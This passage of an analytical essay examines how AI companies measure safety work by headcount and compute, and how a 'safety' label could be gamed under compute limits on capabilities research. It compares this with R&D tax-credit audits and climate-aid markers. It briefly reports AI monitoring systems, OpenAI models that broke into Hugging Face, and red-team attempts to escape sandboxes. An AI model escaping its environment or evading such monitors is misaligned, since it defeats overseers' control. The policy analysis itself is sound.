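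Glass.ai classified people by the subject of their work and covered a fairly broad range of subjects, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and stopping them from sending users into psychosis. It also looked beyond obvious safety titles, to people called "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Some of those people probably aren't employees, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000.

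A search of public profiles will also miss employees who work on safety but don't mention it online, and according to the column, the analysis probably did miss some. Nobody outside the companies can say whether this undercount is larger than the overcount.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was "not siloed into one function" and that Glass.ai's estimate of 119 safety staff at the company materially understated the number of "people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI".

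This dispute is largely about whether to label staff by job or by purpose. An engineer might maintain the software that runs all of a company's experiments, having taken the job because the alignment team depends on that software. Someone reading the engineer's profile would see an infrastructure job. Anthropic could reasonably say that the engineer's work is reducing risk, but the same software also runs the experiments that make the next model more capable.

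In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 50 work on safety teams and another 200 spend a quarter of their time on safety. The safety share is 5% by team, 10% by working time and 25% if everyone who does some safety work counts. Semafor quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that AI safety will at some point be "mostly what we think about" at the company. If a company counted everyone who thinks or cares about safety, its share could approach 100% without anyone changing jobs.

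Working time is probably the fairest of these measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers allocate their time, mainly to learn how far AI is automating research. Companies could use the same records to divide each person's work between safety and capabilities. Someone would still have to label the hours, but a person who spends one afternoon a week on safety wouldn't count as a whole safety researcher.

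Anthropic's objection is more convincing for companies that spread safety work among many departments. According to Blasting News' *OpenAI* (2026), a short report that doesn't name its sources, OpenAI spread responsibility for alignment this way in February 2026 to make safety part of every stage of product development. A count of dedicated safety teams could then fall even if everyone kept doing the same work. But spreading the work out could also hide a real cut, since outsiders would have no separate safety teams to count.

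Headcount is a poor guide to effects. The Mint columnist argues that technology companies get a lot of public credit for small humanitarian projects, and gives two examples. One person mainly wrote Anthropic's 84-page constitution, the moral guidelines for its Claude models, and a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. These examples also show how much a few people can achieve, so a group that makes up 3.4% of a company's staff won't necessarily account for 3.4% of its results.

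### Anthropic's compute figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies allocate compute. In it, Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work.

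Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. Anthropic applied this definition by topic to its own jobs. The definition is broad enough to raise the problems already described for evaluations.

How a company counts work that serves both safety and capability could greatly change its safety share. If 6% of its R&D compute went to safety alone and another 10% went to mixed work, it could report a share of 6% or 16%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its estimates conservative. This may be because it leaves doubtful jobs out of the safety total, but there could be other reasons, such as incomplete logs.

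News reports differ on what another of Anthropic's figures, 12%, measures. Infobae and Business Today report it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as AI-driven R&D's share of all AI R&D compute, which would not measure safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* follows the 6% figure with the statement that for AI-driven R&D "the share was about 12%", which could be read either way.

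The arithmetic is consistent with both readings of the 12% figure. If 12% of AI-driven compute went to safety, and safety's overall share was 6%, then AI-driven work used at most about half of the R&D compute, because otherwise it would have pushed the overall share above 6% by itself. That is compatible with Anthropic's separate estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. But the figure could also mean that AI-driven work used just 12% of the R&D compute, even if Claude led 26% of the work, since a few large training runs can use most of the compute. The first reading is more likely because more outlets arrived at it, but they were all paraphrasing the same post. The 6% figure is safer to quote.

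Other reports describe a different use of the compute. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News reported much the same. Monitoring is an operating safeguard, whereas Infobae's examples are mostly research. "Computing resources" would also include the chips that serve customers, which aren't part of R&D.

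The confusion may come from another part of Anthropic's post, which does concern monitoring. In August, around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. Anthropic reported that the monitor blocked an action about once in 47,000 decisions. That rate is useful information about safety, but it can't be converted into a share of research.

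Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can check the quantity by comparing logged chip-hours with the number of chips a company owns. The safety label is harder to verify, because the auditor could confirm that a job used 10,000 chip-hours and still disagree with the company about whether it was safety research. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

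Measuring by compute also understates some safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some research relies more on human expertise. Ten researchers who spend a year on a theoretical problem might use less compute than one engineer in an afternoon. The undercount hardly matters for a limit on capabilities compute, and Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible for that purpose. It matters much more to someone using the 6% figure to judge how seriously Anthropic takes safety.

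The figures cover a single week, which is a short sample because a large training run could start or finish the next day. Anthropic presents them as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. It would like other companies to publish similar data but concedes that no standard method exists. Without one, a rival that reports 10% may be doing more safety research than Anthropic or may only be counting more topics as safety research.

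### The cost of monitoring at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its new safety monitoring added about 20% compute overhead, a figure unrelated to its 2023 pledge. The company had paused some frontier training after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it was adding new safeguards. Constantin (2026) covered the figure in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

The monitoring starts with detectors that need little compute and examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to specialised AI agents, which analyse it and decide what to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all use of its Astra model, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

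Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is compute on top of the model use being monitored, and that it depends heavily on the workload. It isn't 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, but Xataka's headline says AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute, and 30 of them run models that it has to monitor. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute those models use, it takes another 6 units, making the total 106. Monitoring then takes 5.7% of the company's compute, and none of that share is research.

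The wider programme was more mixed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* has separate headings for securing research environments, expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning and advancing alignment research. Someone counting safety research would clearly include the alignment research but might leave out the security engineering and the everyday cost of monitoring, even though all three could reduce risk.

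By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety as several layers of protection built into training and deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Safety work of this kind is hard to separate from other development work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models, and an accountant could log those attempts as separate jobs and label them safety work. But when OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during a training run, some of the safety work may be part of the run itself, with no separate job to count.

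### One budget under several rules

An invented company makes it easier to see how much the choices matter. It uses 1,000 units of compute in a month, in categories loosely based on the model disclosure by Dean and Larsen:

| Use | Units | Part of R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 400 | Yes |
| Other capabilities experiments | 150 | Yes |
| Human-feedback training | 40 | Yes |
| Alignment and interpretability experiments | 25 | Yes |
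| Monitoring its own AI agents | 20 | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 15 | Yes |
| Serving customers | 250 | No |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 40 | No |
| Idle | 60 | No |

The company's R&D uses 650 units. Its topic list for safety research covers human-feedback training, alignment, interpretability and evaluations, which together use 80 units. Its managers also say they are training the frontier model to study alignment, so counting work by its aim adds another 400.

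An outside assessor applying the differential-impact criterion thinks the human-feedback training mostly makes the product more attractive and adds more risk than it removes. Excluding that training leaves 40 units. Half of those also help the company improve its models a little, so only 20 would pass Dean and Larsen's stricter rule.

| Rule | Units of safety research | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
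|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 480 | 74% | 48% |
| Topic | 80 | 12% | 8% |
| Differential impact, by this assessor's estimates | 40 | 6% | 4% |
| No positive effect on capabilities | 20 | 3% | 2% |

The company can therefore report a safety share anywhere from 2% to 74% without changing what it does. Most of that range comes from the training run, and few outsiders would accept the 74%. Without the run, the share still ranges from 2% to 12%, and reasonable people could defend either figure.

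None of these totals includes monitoring or the misuse classifiers. If the company adds both to its topic list, it could report 140 units of "safety compute", or 14% of its total compute. It could also divide the 140 units by its R&D compute and report 22%. That would be a mistake because the classifiers aren't part of R&D, but a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell.

If the company pauses the training run and leaves those chips idle, its R&D compute falls from 650 units to 250. Safety research by topic then rises from 12% of R&D compute to 32%, even though the company hasn't done any more of it. The pause may well reduce risk, but the company should report it as a pause. Safety's share of all compute stays at 8% if idle chips remain in the total, which is a good reason to publish that figure too.

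Promises to move resources are just as easy to misread. If the company announces that it will move 5% of its compute to safety, it could mean 5% of all compute, which is 50 units, or 5% of R&D compute, which is about 33. A reader might instead expect a 5% increase in the existing safety budget, which is only 4 units. And if the company had previously counted human-feedback training as product development, it could supply 40 of the 50 units by relabelling jobs it was already running.

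A company can also raise its safety headcount by moving staff without changing what they do. If 30 engineers transfer from model training to a safety team but carry on with human-feedback training, the safety headcount rises by 30. If they instead stop working on the next model and build monitors for the current one, the company has made a real change, even though much of the new work may not be research. An outsider would need to know what the engineers did before and after the move to tell these cases apart.

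## Definitions written to limit capabilities compute

A company that stretches its published safety figure today gets better publicity at most. If the law limited capabilities compute, the same stretch would let the company train a stronger model, so it would gain much more from a generous label. Support for some form of pacing is no longer marginal inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support work on tools for it, according to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

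An economic model in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a rough idea of how much relabelling could matter. It assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute used. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, pacing cuts capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. On Gan's assumption, the pace would fall to √(20/66), or 55%, of its original level. If the company also labelled another 10% of its compute as safety research when it was really capabilities work, its true capabilities share would be 30% and the pace would be 67% of the original. Relabelling a tenth of its compute would therefore undo more than a quarter of the slowdown.

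The square root is an assumption, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar point without a formula: each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect. If that's right, only a tight limit would achieve much, and it would also give companies a stronger reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research.

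### What Westover and Sheffield would count

Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of capabilities activities. First, substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should hold even if companies adjust or reframe their work to escape the label. Third, reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how useful the activity is for capabilities.

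Only the first of these requirements concerns effects, and it applies to the category as a whole. A definition can therefore classify an individual job by something easier to judge. A rule that counted every training run above a certain size could satisfy the third requirement even if nobody could say how much a particular run had helped.

A company can get around a rule by reframing its work, which changes only the description, or by adjusting it, which changes the work just enough to qualify. Adjusting is harder to prevent with a rule. For example, a team could test a new training method on a classifier for dangerous requests instead of on a chatbot. The team would produce a safety tool and still learn whether the method works.

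Westover and Sheffield's definition has exemptions, two of which they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Each name combines a subject with a limit on breadth, and the limit mostly determines what is exempt. A filter for questions about one pathogen is clearly narrow, but research on making models follow instructions more reliably is hardly narrow, because it would improve almost everything a model does. Among products, a tool for searching one hospital's records would clearly be narrow. A coding assistant would be harder to classify, because it serves a single occupation but AI companies use the same coding ability to build their next model.

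The exemptions leave room for safety work and preserve outside access to models. Westover and Sheffield value that access because it spreads power and information about what the models can do. Fist, Khan and colleagues go further in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any intervention to minimise delays in the spread of existing AI, or even to speed it up. A limit that counted all product work would do badly by that standard.

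Westover and Sheffield don't treat either narrow exemption as essential. If the definition proves hard to adjudicate, they suggest removing one or both.

They would rather wrongly count work than wrongly exempt it, except that they don't much mind how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. This exception is riskier than it looks, because an activity that uses little compute can still matter a great deal. RLHF accounted for little of the compute behind InstructGPT but made the model much more useful. The exception also has to apply to the combined compute of related jobs, because a company could otherwise split one large project into hundreds of negligible ones.

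### Where Dean and Larsen draw the line

In Supplement C, Dean and Larsen distinguish capabilities research from other research. They count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities. The central cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AI systems, and using models internally for any of these.

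Dean and Larsen treat serving customers as a separate category, but they track the part of it that feeds back into capabilities, for example when a company trains on its customers' conversations. In their example disclosure, this part takes 2% of compute. They add it to the 64% for capabilities R&D and use the total, 66%, as the starting point for pacing.

They admit that a crisp definition is difficult and that there are many edge cases. The strictness of their wording also varies. The basic rule refers to "any" positive effect on capabilities, but R&D can avoid the capabilities label if its effect is "minimal", and internal model use can count as safety if the effect isn't "significant". They add that the exact definition isn't that important as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that have "large" effects on capabilities. The sensible reading is probably that trivial effects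 don't matter, because almost any experiment teaches researchers something about training models. Someone would still have to decide which effects are trivial, and a company near its limit would dispute that decision.

The two proposals mix tests of topic, aim and effect:

| Proposal | Rule | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Westover and Sheffield | Restricting the category must slow AI progress | Effect, for the category as a whole |
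| Westover and Sheffield | Exempt narrow safety activities and narrow product development | Topic, with a limit on breadth |
| Westover and Sheffield | Don't worry about activities that use very little compute | Size |
| Dean and Larsen | Count data work, algorithm experiments and the training of more capable systems | Mostly topic |
| Dean and Larsen | Count internal model use in service of that work | Aim |
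| Dean and Larsen | Count R&D that has more than a minimal effect on capabilities | Effect |
| Dean and Larsen | Track customer use that later feeds into capabilities | What the company does with the results |

None of these rules classifies a project by how much it reduces risk, so a project that makes the world much safer can still count as capabilities work.

The proposals agree on a lot, but they aren't independent. They came out on the same day, 17 November 2026, and Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on their drafts. No regulator has enforced either one, and Westover and Sheffield's post drew no early comments on the forum where they published it. It is still a prediction that reasonable experts would largely agree on the labels, though it would be easy to test.

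### When safety has to be proved

Dean and Larsen define capabilities R&D as all R&D that doesn't qualify for another category. A job therefore counts towards the limit unless the company shows that it belongs elsewhere.

A company might use 100 units of compute for R&D, with 50 going to work that is plainly capabilities, 10 to work that is plainly safety and 40 to doubtful work (the numbers are invented). Its capabilities total is 90 units if the doubtful work counts as capabilities and 50 if it doesn't. Under a limit of 60 units on capabilities compute, the company would have to cut 30 units in the first case and none in the second, though its work is the same in both.

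How much doubt justifies counting a job depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a job has probability *p* of advancing capability, and wrongly exempting it does *r* times as much harm as wrongly counting it. Exempting the job is better only if *p* is less than 1/(1 + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a job should be exempt when it is less than 50% likely to advance capability. If wrongly exempting is nine times worse, the company has to show that the probability is below 10%.

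Exempting doubtful jobs by default lets a company gain by describing its work vaguely, while counting them gives it a reason to explain what each job did and who used the results. But a company can't prove that a finding will never help anyone build a stronger model. It can at most show that it hasn't used the finding that way, so in practice a strict default would have to accept evidence about use in place of evidence about effects.

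The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes something closer to the opposite default. A government would specify which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources out of those activities, for example into serving customers or developing new applications. Research not on the list would continue as before. Useful work is therefore less likely to be restricted just because nobody thought to exempt it, but a company can avoid the incentives by keeping a project off the list, and the government has to anticipate new methods before companies adopt them.

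### The definitions applied to three kinds of work

An interpretability study of how a small public model represents refusals uses little compute, so Westover and Sheffield wouldn't worry much about its label. Dean and Larsen would exempt it if it had a minimal effect on capabilities. An interpretability method for steering the training of a stronger model would count towards the limit under Dean and Larsen's rule, and would be hard to call narrow. The disputes would be about expensive studies of a frontier model's internals whose uses nobody yet knows. Both proposals would probably count these, which would put much curiosity-driven research under the limit.

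Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually makes a model more useful, so it counts as capabilities compute under Dean and Larsen's rule, whatever its safety benefits. It also looks too broad for Westover and Sheffield's narrow safety exemption. A company could try to separate out the training that only teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, which might well be exempt. But if the company trained for refusals and general helpfulness in a single job, Dean and Larsen's rule would count the whole job. The same work could therefore raise safety's share in a count of papers while using up the company's capabilities allowance.

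Dean and Larsen list evaluations under internal model use, which counts as safety compute if it has no significant effect on capabilities. An ordinary pre-release test for dangerous capabilities such as hacking would qualify. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to bring out its full hacking ability is harder to classify, because under a literal reading it is training a more capable system, even if the evaluators delete the copy afterwards. Westover and Sheffield prefer to overcount, so their definition would probably also count this fine-tuning as capabilities compute unless it fits the narrow safety exemption. A company close to its limit could then save compute by running a weaker test, so both definitions would be better with an explicit exemption for copies used only in the test. If the company later trained its next model on the hacking tasks, that training would count as capabilities compute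 under Dean and Larsen's rule.

### Who gives up the compute

A limit on capabilities compute frees chips that could be used to meet a requirement for more safety research. Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers. In the baseline, a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI system that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts.

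Capability advances at a rate of *φ*(*F*)√(*xK*), where *x* is the share of compute used for research, *K* is the company's total compute and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with a model of capability *F*. Total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share delays the finish by only 4.1 months, partly because the rate depends on the square root of research compute and partly because the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

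Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later risk by *e*^(−*S*). Half of the learning in the baseline needs no dedicated compute, since it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.

Some of the risk accumulates with each month spent at a given capability level, and some comes with each step to a higher level. Slower capability research means more months of exposure, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the dangerous levels arrive. In the baseline, the added knowledge outweighs the added exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

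Taking it from research has another cost, however. Once the company finishes, it no longer needs chips for capability research and can give them to customers. Slower research postpones that date as well as the better models. Gan compares the reduction in risk with the services customers lose:

- If customers can use all the freed chips, which would raise their share to 95%, taking compute from customers cuts the model's measure of risk by 0.084 per unit of lost service, and taking it from research cuts it by 0.062.
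- If customers can't use any of them and stay at 45%, the figures are 0.084 and 0.111.

Gan's main result is a break-even point at a customer share of 63.5% after the finish. Above that share, extra safety compute is better taken from customers than from capability research, but below it capability research should contribute too.

Gan also finds that a company should do more of its safety research early, relative to serving customers, because early safety knowledge protects against more of the later risk and the chips used to serve customers become more valuable as models improve. A rule that schedules safety research this way, and reduces the services customers receive over the 18 months by 11.5%, lowers the probability of a catastrophic loss of control from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

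The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. With a starting probability of 25%, the same rule brings it down to 14%. In both cases the break-even point stays at 63.5%, but other assumptions can move it or reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Baseline | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
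| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above about 64%, research is the cheaper source even if customers can use all the freed chips |
| Services customers may lose | 11.5% | At 34.5%, research is the cheaper source whatever customers can use |
| How productive safety research is | Fitted to the worked example | Below about 16% of the baseline, taking compute from research cuts risk by less than taking it from customers |
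| Danger after the finish | None | The break-even point never rises above 66.2% |

Some results follow from the model's structure and don't depend on these numbers. For example, if safety work doesn't advance capability, taking compute from customers doesn't change when any capability arrives. The figures, and the choice between the two sources for a particular company, depend on the calibration.

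According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan takes this share as exceeding the 64% threshold in the table, which would make capability research the cheaper source of compute for that company. But the 73% can also include spending on safety research or idle chips. If these and other uses took up more than nine of the 73 percentage points, capability research would fall below the threshold. The choice of source therefore depends partly on how somebody labels the company's computing jobs. Gan leaves this problem out of the model by assuming that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the split.

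Gan also considers a regulator that has to fix the split of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan compares each fixed split with the best split for each possible technology and looks for the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Among the constant splits Gan tested, committing early made the outcome only slightly worse as long as safety work didn't also advance capability. If it does, moving compute from customers to safety can bring dangerous capabilities forward, and the regulator can't tell in advance which splits are acceptable.

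This is an argument for a strict definition like Dean and Larsen's, which keeps work that advances capability out of the safety share. A looser topic list that included RLHF would bring back the problem. But a strict definition may leave too little work to fill the share. Gan's best constant customer-funded rule gives safety research almost 15% of compute, while in Dean and Larsen's example only 4% goes to R&D that they don't count as capabilities work.

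### Objections to a strict limit

A strict default could reduce useful safety research. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a project that helps a lot with safety and a little with capability must compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same limited compute. A company that mainly wants a stronger model will keep the projects that improve capability most per chip, so it may first cut those that improve it least. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies, but a company that does a lot of mixed safety work could lose more under the rule than a rival that does none.

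Exempting more safety work would help with this but would give companies more to exploit. They might split a project so that the useful results come from the exempt part. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen exempt projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. That would expose crude relabelling, though a well-written description could still hide what the company learned.

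Counting everything as capabilities work would end most of these arguments. The AI Futures Project's simplest option for a temporary pause comes close to this, since companies could have to spend all their compute running models for outside users. A regulator would then mostly need to distinguish outside use from internal use, though it would still have to watch for companies training on customers' inputs. The companies would have no compute left for alignment experiments, which might be acceptable for a few months but would work poorly in a long slowdown meant to give safety research time to catch up.

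Another way to avoid labels is to limit results instead of activities. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity after pretraining has improved over time, and has proposed using it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A limit on how fast it may fall would apply equally to training runs done for safety and for profit. But it would not count improvements made after pretraining, including those from human-feedback training, so a company could stay within the limit and still release a much more capable model.

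## How other fields audit labels on research and spending

Tax authorities and courts regularly decide whether a company's work is really research, because many governments refund part of what companies spend on research and development (R&D). The companies label their own work and gain directly from a generous label. An AI company would be in the same position under a limit on capabilities compute, though no regulator has yet had to decide whether a computing job counts as safety research.

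### The American research credit

The US gives companies a tax credit worth 20% of their qualified research spending above a base amount. The Seventh Circuit's *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner* (2023), a federal appeals court decision, sets out four tests that the work has to pass:

- The company spent the money on activities intended to remove uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product.
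- The purpose was to discover technological information.
- The company intended to use that information in a new or improved product or process.
- At least 80% of the research activities were part of a process of experimentation, aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

These tests are mostly about aims, but the last also depends on what the staff did. None of them requires the research to succeed, and the size of the technological advance doesn't matter. The company has to prove its claim and keep records detailed enough to support it.

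Little Sandy Coal, the parent of an Indiana shipbuilder, claimed the research tax credit for 11 vessels of kinds it had never built before. The trial focused on two of them, a tanker barge and a dry dock. The tax authority didn't dispute that the shipbuilder had designed both for purposes that qualified, but the company still lost because it couldn't show how much of the work was experimentation. It had estimated the percentage of time its engineers, managers and draftsmen spent on research. One witness called 60% "reasonable" for the lead engineer. But the engineer also managed payrolls, prepared bids and dealt with customers, and the company had no adequate record of how he divided his time.

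Little Sandy also argued that designing the vessels must have been research because they were so new. The court rejected this because the test applies to a company's activities, not to its product. A company can claim for a single part of a product if that part involved enough experimentation, and the court thought some of the tanker's redesigned parts might have qualified. But Little Sandy had claimed for whole vessels, and its records didn't separate the work on each part.

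The Seventh Circuit's view of prototypes is relevant to a company that trains a frontier model to study alignment. A lower court had refused to count the wages for building a prototype as experimentation, so experimentation made up at most 19.6% of the wages for the tanker, when 80% was required. The Seventh Circuit disagreed with this rule, partly because the result would depend on how expensive the prototype was to build. It held that building a prototype can be part of an experiment, but only if the company uses it to evaluate alternatives methodically. The shipbuilder's tests of the finished vessels mainly checked whether they met the customers' specifications.

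By similar reasoning, an expensive training run could be part of an alignment experiment if the company had planned in advance what it would use the model to test. This test is much looser than Dean and Larsen's rule, under which the run would be capabilities work however good the plan was.

In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2019), the US Tax Court disallowed about $239,000 in research tax credits that a flour producer had claimed over two years. The company's accountants had prepared studies to support the claims, using interviews and company documents, but many of the documents had no date or known author. The court found little evidence that the company had formed hypotheses, tested them and refined them.

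Siemer later said that, in one project, it had been uncertain whether a new milling machine could run faster than 3,600 revolutions per minute. But the manufacturer had given the company data from 2009, before the project, that contradicted this claim by including wheat tests at up to 4,500.

The court also rejected some of the tax authority's arguments, ruling that Siemer didn't need to employ anyone with a science or engineering degree and could face the same uncertainty for more than one year. Bloomberg Tax's *Case* (2019) reports that the court found Siemer had relied on its accountants in good faith, so the claim wasn't necessarily dishonest.

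Research can also fail to qualify for the credit because of its subject or purpose. For example, the credit doesn't cover research into style or taste. The US Tax Court (2021) refused it to a fashion designer whose staff used knowledge common in their field to turn sketches into garments.

### Random audits in Britain

Court cases show how claims fail but not how often, because the claims that reach court aren't a random sample. Britain has better evidence of how often they fail. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, gives relief for projects that seek an advance in science or technology by trying to resolve an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily settle. The definition excludes advances in the arts, humanities and social sciences (HMRC, 2023), so a project must qualify by both subject and aim. Companies have to explain how the project would produce an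 advance if it succeeded, so a failed project can qualify.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, originally estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6% of R&D tax relief for 2020–21. Its compliance officers then fully audited 500 randomly chosen claims from small and medium-sized companies, and HMRC used the results to raise its estimate for that year to 16.7%. For the small-business scheme alone, the estimate rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

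A second round of random audits covered claims for 2021–22. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that 49% of claims from small and medium-sized companies were fully compliant. Another 21% included some real R&D but claimed too much, and 30% included no qualifying R&D. The error rate by value was only about a quarter, because larger claims tended to be more accurate. Among companies that spent over £1 million, 75% of claims were fully compliant.

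Auditors found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases, so most of the bad claims probably came from mistakes, carelessness or wishful readings of the rules. About half of the companies used a specialist R&D agent, and 28% of the relief in their claims, by value, was wrong, compared with 21% in the rest. HMRC gives the example of a restaurant whose agent persuades it to claim for developing recipes and keeps £1,600 of the £4,000 refund. The error rate could also be higher with agents because companies with weaker claims are more likely to hire them.

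In 2023–24, 77% of HMRC's ordinary checks led to a correction, which is much higher than the error rate across all claims because HMRC targets those that look risky. An auditor of AI companies would also have to choose between checking the most suspicious jobs, which finds more errors, and checking random ones, which shows how common errors are.

The British error rate has since fallen. The National Audit Office reports HMRC's revised estimate of 9.9% for 2022–23, down from 17.6% the year before. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* puts the rate for 2023–24 at 6.4%, though the plausible range is 3.8% to 11.1%.

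Better records may be part of the reason. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit information about their projects with each claim and name a responsible company officer. Before that, about half of claimants sent no supporting information. But HMRC also increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500 and changed how it estimates errors by large companies, and the government made the small-business scheme less generous, so these figures don't show how much difference the new forms made. The remaining errors were large enough for the National Audit Office to qualify its audit opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts.

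### Climate labels on foreign aid

The Rio markers are a closer parallel to a label for safety research, because they record whether spending has a particular public purpose. Donor governments apply them to their own aid projects, using a system developed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The climate markers show whether climate is a project's principal objective, a significant but secondary objective, or not an objective. Most developed countries use this data when they report their climate aid to the United Nations, so a donor that labels its projects generously appears to give more climate aid.

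Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*, checked the labels against project descriptions from 21 donors between 1995 and 2007. They searched the descriptions for keywords and coded some projects by hand. According to a news report on the research, around a third of the projects marked as mitigation (reducing greenhouse-gas emissions) had no relevance to climate, and nearly three quarters didn't qualify as mitigation. The questionable projects included a film festival in Belgium and one called "savannah elephant vocalisation".

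The two figures differ so much because a project can be related to climate without reducing emissions. Two audits of safety research could differ in a similar way if one counted every project relevant to safety and the other counted only projects designed to reduce a particular risk.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa suspected that politics explained some of the errors, since aid agencies benefit from public support for climate policy. Neumann-Noel notes in *Climate Aid Reporting* (2022) that the political factors they considered included green parties' share of the vote. In a paper for Germanwatch, an environmental and development organisation, Junghans and Harmeling found similar problems with a later marker for projects that help countries adapt to climate change. They suggest that staff may have coded projects too quickly, worked from unclear definitions or mislabelled projects for political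 reasons. These explanations call for different remedies, since a clearer definition would help a hurried official but wouldn't stop a government that wanted to report a bigger total.

Evidence on the adaptation marker is more limited. Neumann-Noel describes several studies of it as small-scale, based on short periods and case studies, so they can't provide an error rate for climate aid as a whole.

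Checking an aim against a project description also has limits. The markers are about objectives, but researchers who search for keywords are partly testing the subject. They could wrongly reject a project because an official forgot to mention its climate objective, or wrongly accept one because an official knew which words to include. Tax auditors can do better because they can ask for time records and test results, and question the people who did the work.

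### Recording subject and aim separately

The OECD's Frascati Manual, the standard guide to collecting R&D statistics, lets statisticians avoid choosing between topic and intent by first separating R&D from other activities. To count as R&D, work must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. These criteria would exclude running a misuse classifier for customers, however useful that is for safety, but could include developing a better one.

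The manual classifies research separately by field and by socio-economic objective, so a study gets one label of each kind. If a defence ministry funds a study of how a nerve agent damages the lungs so that it can protect soldiers, the field is medical science and the objective is defence.

An AI company could report its work the same way. It might list alignment as the subject of human-feedback training and a better product as the main objective. Readers could then see how much of its alignment work the company did for safety, which a single safety percentage wouldn't show. The company would still have to report its objectives honestly.

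The Frascati system is weaker evidence about gaming than the other two. Organisations that carry out or fund R&D supply the figures, and national statistical offices compile them and can query inconsistencies. A company doesn't receive a refund for putting its research in a particular field, so it has less reason to exaggerate. The statistics also lack an error rate comparable to the one from HMRC's random audits.

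### What carries over to AI companies

All these systems use a mixture of topic and aim, and none requires anyone to show that the work had the desired effect:

| System | Topic | Aim | Is a good outcome required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research credit | Physical or biological science, engineering or computer science | To find information for a new or improved product or process | No |
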